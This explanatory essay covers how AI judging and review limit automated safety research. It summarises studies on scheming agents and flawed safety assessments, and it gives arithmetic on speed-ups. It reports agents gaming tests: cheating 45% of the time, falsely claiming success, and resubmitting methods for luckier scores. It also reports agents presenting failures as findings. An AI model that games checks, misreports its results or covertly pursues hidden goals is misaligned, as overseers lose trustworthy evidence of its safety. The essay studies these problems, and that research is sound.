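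Anthropic also publishes what it thinks safety requires of the whole industry, alongside what it plans to do itself. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If the comparison with other companies plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Developers who tune ε could similarly publish the value that the evidence about e requires alongside the value they use. In the worked example, they would acknowledge that the second argument requires at least 12% and that they use 8%.

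Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its earlier commitments. The company remains free to do more than the policy requires. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, keeps the three commitments and adds that Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. He also announced a 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and in the same post recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days.

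## How do these choices affect the pace of safety and capability research?

Careful judging takes time as well as money. An expert panel works more slowly than a single rater, and a higher error tolerance means more arguments go back for further work. These delays slow a project more when human judging is a larger share of the work. That share is usually smaller in capability research, which tries to make AI systems more powerful, than in safety research.

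Bowkis and colleagues trace the difference to what researchers can measure. A capability team trains a model, tests it on a benchmark, adjusts the training and repeats. An alignment team wants to know whether a deployed model will take harmful actions, but it can't safely find out by giving the model the chance. Instead, it runs honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and probes of the model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about the deployed model, which no automatic score can determine.

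### How judging limits the speed-up

Suppose human judging takes up a share h of a project, AI does everything else a times faster, and a stricter standard makes the judging take j times as long. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (jh + (1 − h)/a).

When j equals 1, this is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much a program speeds up overall when only part of it runs faster.

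Suppose a project used to take 100 days, ten of them spent on judging. If AI does the other 90 days' work 20 times faster, the project takes 14.5 days, about 6.9 times faster than before. If expert panels triple the judging time, the project takes 34.5 days and is only 2.9 times faster. If only one of the original 100 days was spent on judging, and that day's work takes as long as before, the project takes about six days, almost 17 times faster.

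| Share of work that is judging | Time judging takes | Speed-up if AI does the rest 20 times faster | Speed-up if AI does the rest 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | As before | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 10% | Tripled | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 1% | As before | 16.8 | 50 |
| 1% | Tripled | 12.6 | 25 |

If AI is 20 times faster and both projects adopt expert panels, the project with more judging loses 58% of its speed and the other loses 25%. Faster AI widens the gap between them. Without panels, the project with less judging speeds up 2.4 times as much as the other when AI is 20 times faster, and 5.5 times as much when AI is 100 times faster. With panels, the project with more judging cannot exceed 3.3 times its original speed, however fast AI becomes.

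Three experts can read the same argument at the same time, so tripling the expert hours doesn't have to triple the delay, but it will if the same few experts have a queue of other arguments to read. Nobody has measured the 10% and 1% shares, and they vary within each field, since some safety work has automatic scores and some capability research depends on human judgement.

### Errors that survive review

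In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps show that the next is safe. People and agents combine their research into an "overall safety assessment", which estimates the probability that the next agent isn't scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. The developer deploys that agent if the assessment is good enough.

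Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first agent is not scheming and consider what could still go wrong. The team might fail to find a way to align the next agent, but it would at least know that it had failed. They are more worried about an assessment that convinces everyone but is wrong.

Human research contains such errors too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a better theory forced them to give it up. Later work exposed that mistake, whereas a mistaken safety assessment may come to light only after deployment. The paper gives four reasons why reviewers may find errors in AI-made research harder to catch:

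- Training rewards research that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that people miss.
- Agents make mistakes that no human would. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would tell the model under test what the test was for.
- Solutions for very advanced systems may depend on concepts that people can't follow.
- Agents share weights, training data and training methods, so the same mistake may appear in many of their papers.

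Bowkis and colleagues add that agents can produce far more research than people, which puts reviewers under pressure to hurry. They also cite results from impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People can still catch many errors of this kind fairly easily, so these figures don't show that false claims survive review.

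### Ten papers and one assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if the results of every paper it relies on are correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but share an assumption about how AI systems behave. A reader who treats the papers as independent evidence will be too confident.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of scheming before any evidence is considered. Each paper reports a reassuring result that a safe agent would always produce and a scheming one would produce half the time. If the papers are independent, ten such results reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. But if the papers share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and every agent would produce these results if it were false, the probability is about 9%. AI could write ten more papers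 with the same assumption in an afternoon, but they would barely change that probability.

Reviewers can spot some connections between papers, such as a shared technique, but not all. A group of papers can also depend on one another in ways that comparing them in pairs doesn't reveal. Asking an agent to pick the few most important papers would simplify the task, but people would then have to trust its selection.

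Bowkis and colleagues suggest that agents could periodically carry out a few new studies designed to capture what a large body of research has found. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its success would measure how much those studies had captured. People would then have less to read, but a good summary of research that rests on a false assumption may well repeat that assumption.

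The paper argues that these errors are likely but doesn't estimate how often they would occur. Its argument applies most strongly to research that relies on human judgement at important steps, and not all safety research does.

### Safety research that has a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) deliberately picked ten failures that benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research and proposed ways to retrain a small open model. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and the search lasted up to 48 hours.

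For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the new method closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

Raising a score from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They never saw the test questions and weren't allowed to copy a stronger model's behaviour. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

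For all ten failures, the best method beat the untrained model on an extra benchmark the agents didn't know about. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and reduced nearly all the failures in simulated conversations. But when agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. The results therefore depended heavily on the people who chose and checked the benchmarks.

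Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which researchers had submitted ideas, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' best score came from about 150 attempts. An hour of work cost about $4 for an agent and $150 for a researcher. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

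In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 had spent those hours trying to raise the model's score on this kind of audit, so 65% may overstate the improvement.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the confirmed cases became a reported method, though the monitor may have missed other cheating.

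These results don't contradict Bowkis and colleagues, because Chen and colleagues chose tasks where success is measured by a fixed test rather than a reviewer's opinion. The results show that some safety research can proceed almost as quickly as capability research, because people approve the benchmarks only once and agents can then try hundreds of methods. But the researchers warn that more serious failures may appear only when agents work for days at a time, which would make each trial much slower. They expect that alignment may then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

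### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was designed for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model usage for each question, plus computing power for experiments.

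The authors scored the two results 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. But the agents had handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Most of the collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

The agents' research judgement was much worse. They began with sensible hypotheses, tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and gave them up when they failed these weak tests. They then presented the failures as findings. One agent tried several signals for detecting unusual data and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". AI reviewers identified many of the same weaknesses during the work, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half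 of their usage budget unused.

A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar problems. The evidence is still limited, since it covers only two questions, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model.

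In terms of the earlier formula, these agents sped up everything except the judging, and the specialists who judged the results found them unusable. Assessing each paper required detailed knowledge of the question, so a laboratory that received 50 such papers a week would need many more specialists just to reject them.

The experiment also complicates the comparison between safety and capability research, because open-ended capability research needs good judgement too. Kirgis and colleagues don't know what share of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended rather than aimed at raising a known score. If that share is large, the 1% figure for judging in capability research is too low, and the gap in speed is smaller than the example suggests.

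### What happens when reviewers fall behind

Output grew faster than review at one commercial software company, where the chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before merging it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company between January 2024 and April 2026.

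| Measure | Early 2025, or start of the trend | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Only part of the increase in output is due to AI. The company didn't assign the tools at random, and the researchers' main estimate is that adopting and using them multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. The added pull requests were larger, and a larger share of them added features or fixed bugs, so developers weren't simply splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

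The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The company kept pace by letting work bypass human review, and late in the period it began using AI review and automatic approval for pull requests. Reviewers still wrote more comments in total, but the number of pull requests without a written human comment roughly quadrupled, and the number with no human review grew about ninefold.

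The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and follow-up fixes didn't clearly increase, which is mildly reassuring about the automated reviews. But He and colleagues note that these measures miss many defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. A subtle security flaw could remain in the software for years without anyone reversing the change that introduced it.

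The company's official target counted merged pull requests, so it measured the extra output but not the loss of human attention. A safety team under pressure to match a capability team's pace could also give up human attention for more output, and Irving's rule of setting the error tolerance by what keeps AI useful would not prevent this.

### Counting only the results that are right

The value of faster but less reliable research depends on what happens to the errors. Suppose one safety team uses ordinary review, works 6.9 times faster than before, and gets 30% of its findings wrong. Another uses expert panels, works 2.9 times faster, and gets 5% wrong. In the time one project used to take, the first team produces about 4.8 correct findings and 2.1 false ones, while the second produces about 2.8 and 0.1.

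The first team's approach may well be better for capability research. If a supposed improvement doesn't raise the benchmark score, the team drops it and loses a few days. It keeps nearly five real improvements instead of fewer than three.

A safety assessment may be sound only if all its findings are correct. If it depends on ten findings and errors are independent, the first team's assessment is sound about 3% of the time and the second team's about 60%. Although the first team completes more than twice as many assessments, the second completes about nine times as many sound ones. The first team also can't tell which of its assessments are sound, so it can't use only those.

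The figures depend heavily on the assumptions. An assessment with enough redundancy could remain sound despite a few false findings, as stable arguments do in debate. Errors with a shared cause would also change the figures, because they tend to cluster in some assessments and leave others intact. A team that can't afford expert panels for every finding could run automatic tests on everything and reserve its experts for the findings that would change its conclusion.

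### Does better feedback speed up capabilities too?

Critics of research on human feedback argue that it makes AI systems more useful and therefore more profitable, which attracts investment and speeds up capability research. The argument began with RLHF, the method of training on human preferences that Paul Christiano and others developed partly for safety reasons.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends the work he did on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. According to *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, he described it as a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder alignment problems, such as debate. For instance, researchers can't easily study how an AI system exploits human judgements until they can train one on those judgements. But he doesn't think all progress on RLHF counts as progress on alignment.

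Christiano also argued that RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time, because training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found this hard to reconcile with the success of ChatGPT, which the commenter thought differed from GPT-3 mainly in its use of RLHF. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capability research as an investment of about $10 billion, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation.

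OpenAI's early experiments give the critics some support, because raters preferred a small model trained with human feedback to one more than 100 times its size. But that training included imitation as well as reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show how much RLHF added. The $10 billion figure is also one person's guess, and it depends on how much of the excitement about ChatGPT came from its training method.

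Another participant in the discussion of Christiano's essay thought that RLHF would probably have been developed without safety researchers, and that the team behind ChatGPT would have used it or found something equally good. If so, safety researchers did little harm by working on RLHF early, but they also contributed less. People still dispute how much sooner RLHF arrived because of them and whether they made good use of the extra time.

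The same question now applies to scalable oversight. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, debate training made a model about two percentage points better at mathematics than training with an AI judge alone. A capability team would have little use for this gain, because mathematics problems have known answers and training on those answers worked even better. Better oversight would matter more to capability research on questions without known answers, such as which experiment to run next. Kirgis and colleagues write that a reliable way to judge AI research "could drive quick progress using reinforcement learning". An oversight method good enough to automate difficult safety research might therefore also remove one of the main obstacles to automating capability research.

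Some improvements in oversight have this effect more than others. Lowering the judges' true error rate, e, gives developers a better training signal for any kind of model. Raising the tolerance, ε, makes a protocol reject more of the fragile arguments, which protects people from false conclusions but does little to make a model more capable. A company selling medical or legal advice might pay for that protection, but a team trying to raise a benchmark score has little reason to.
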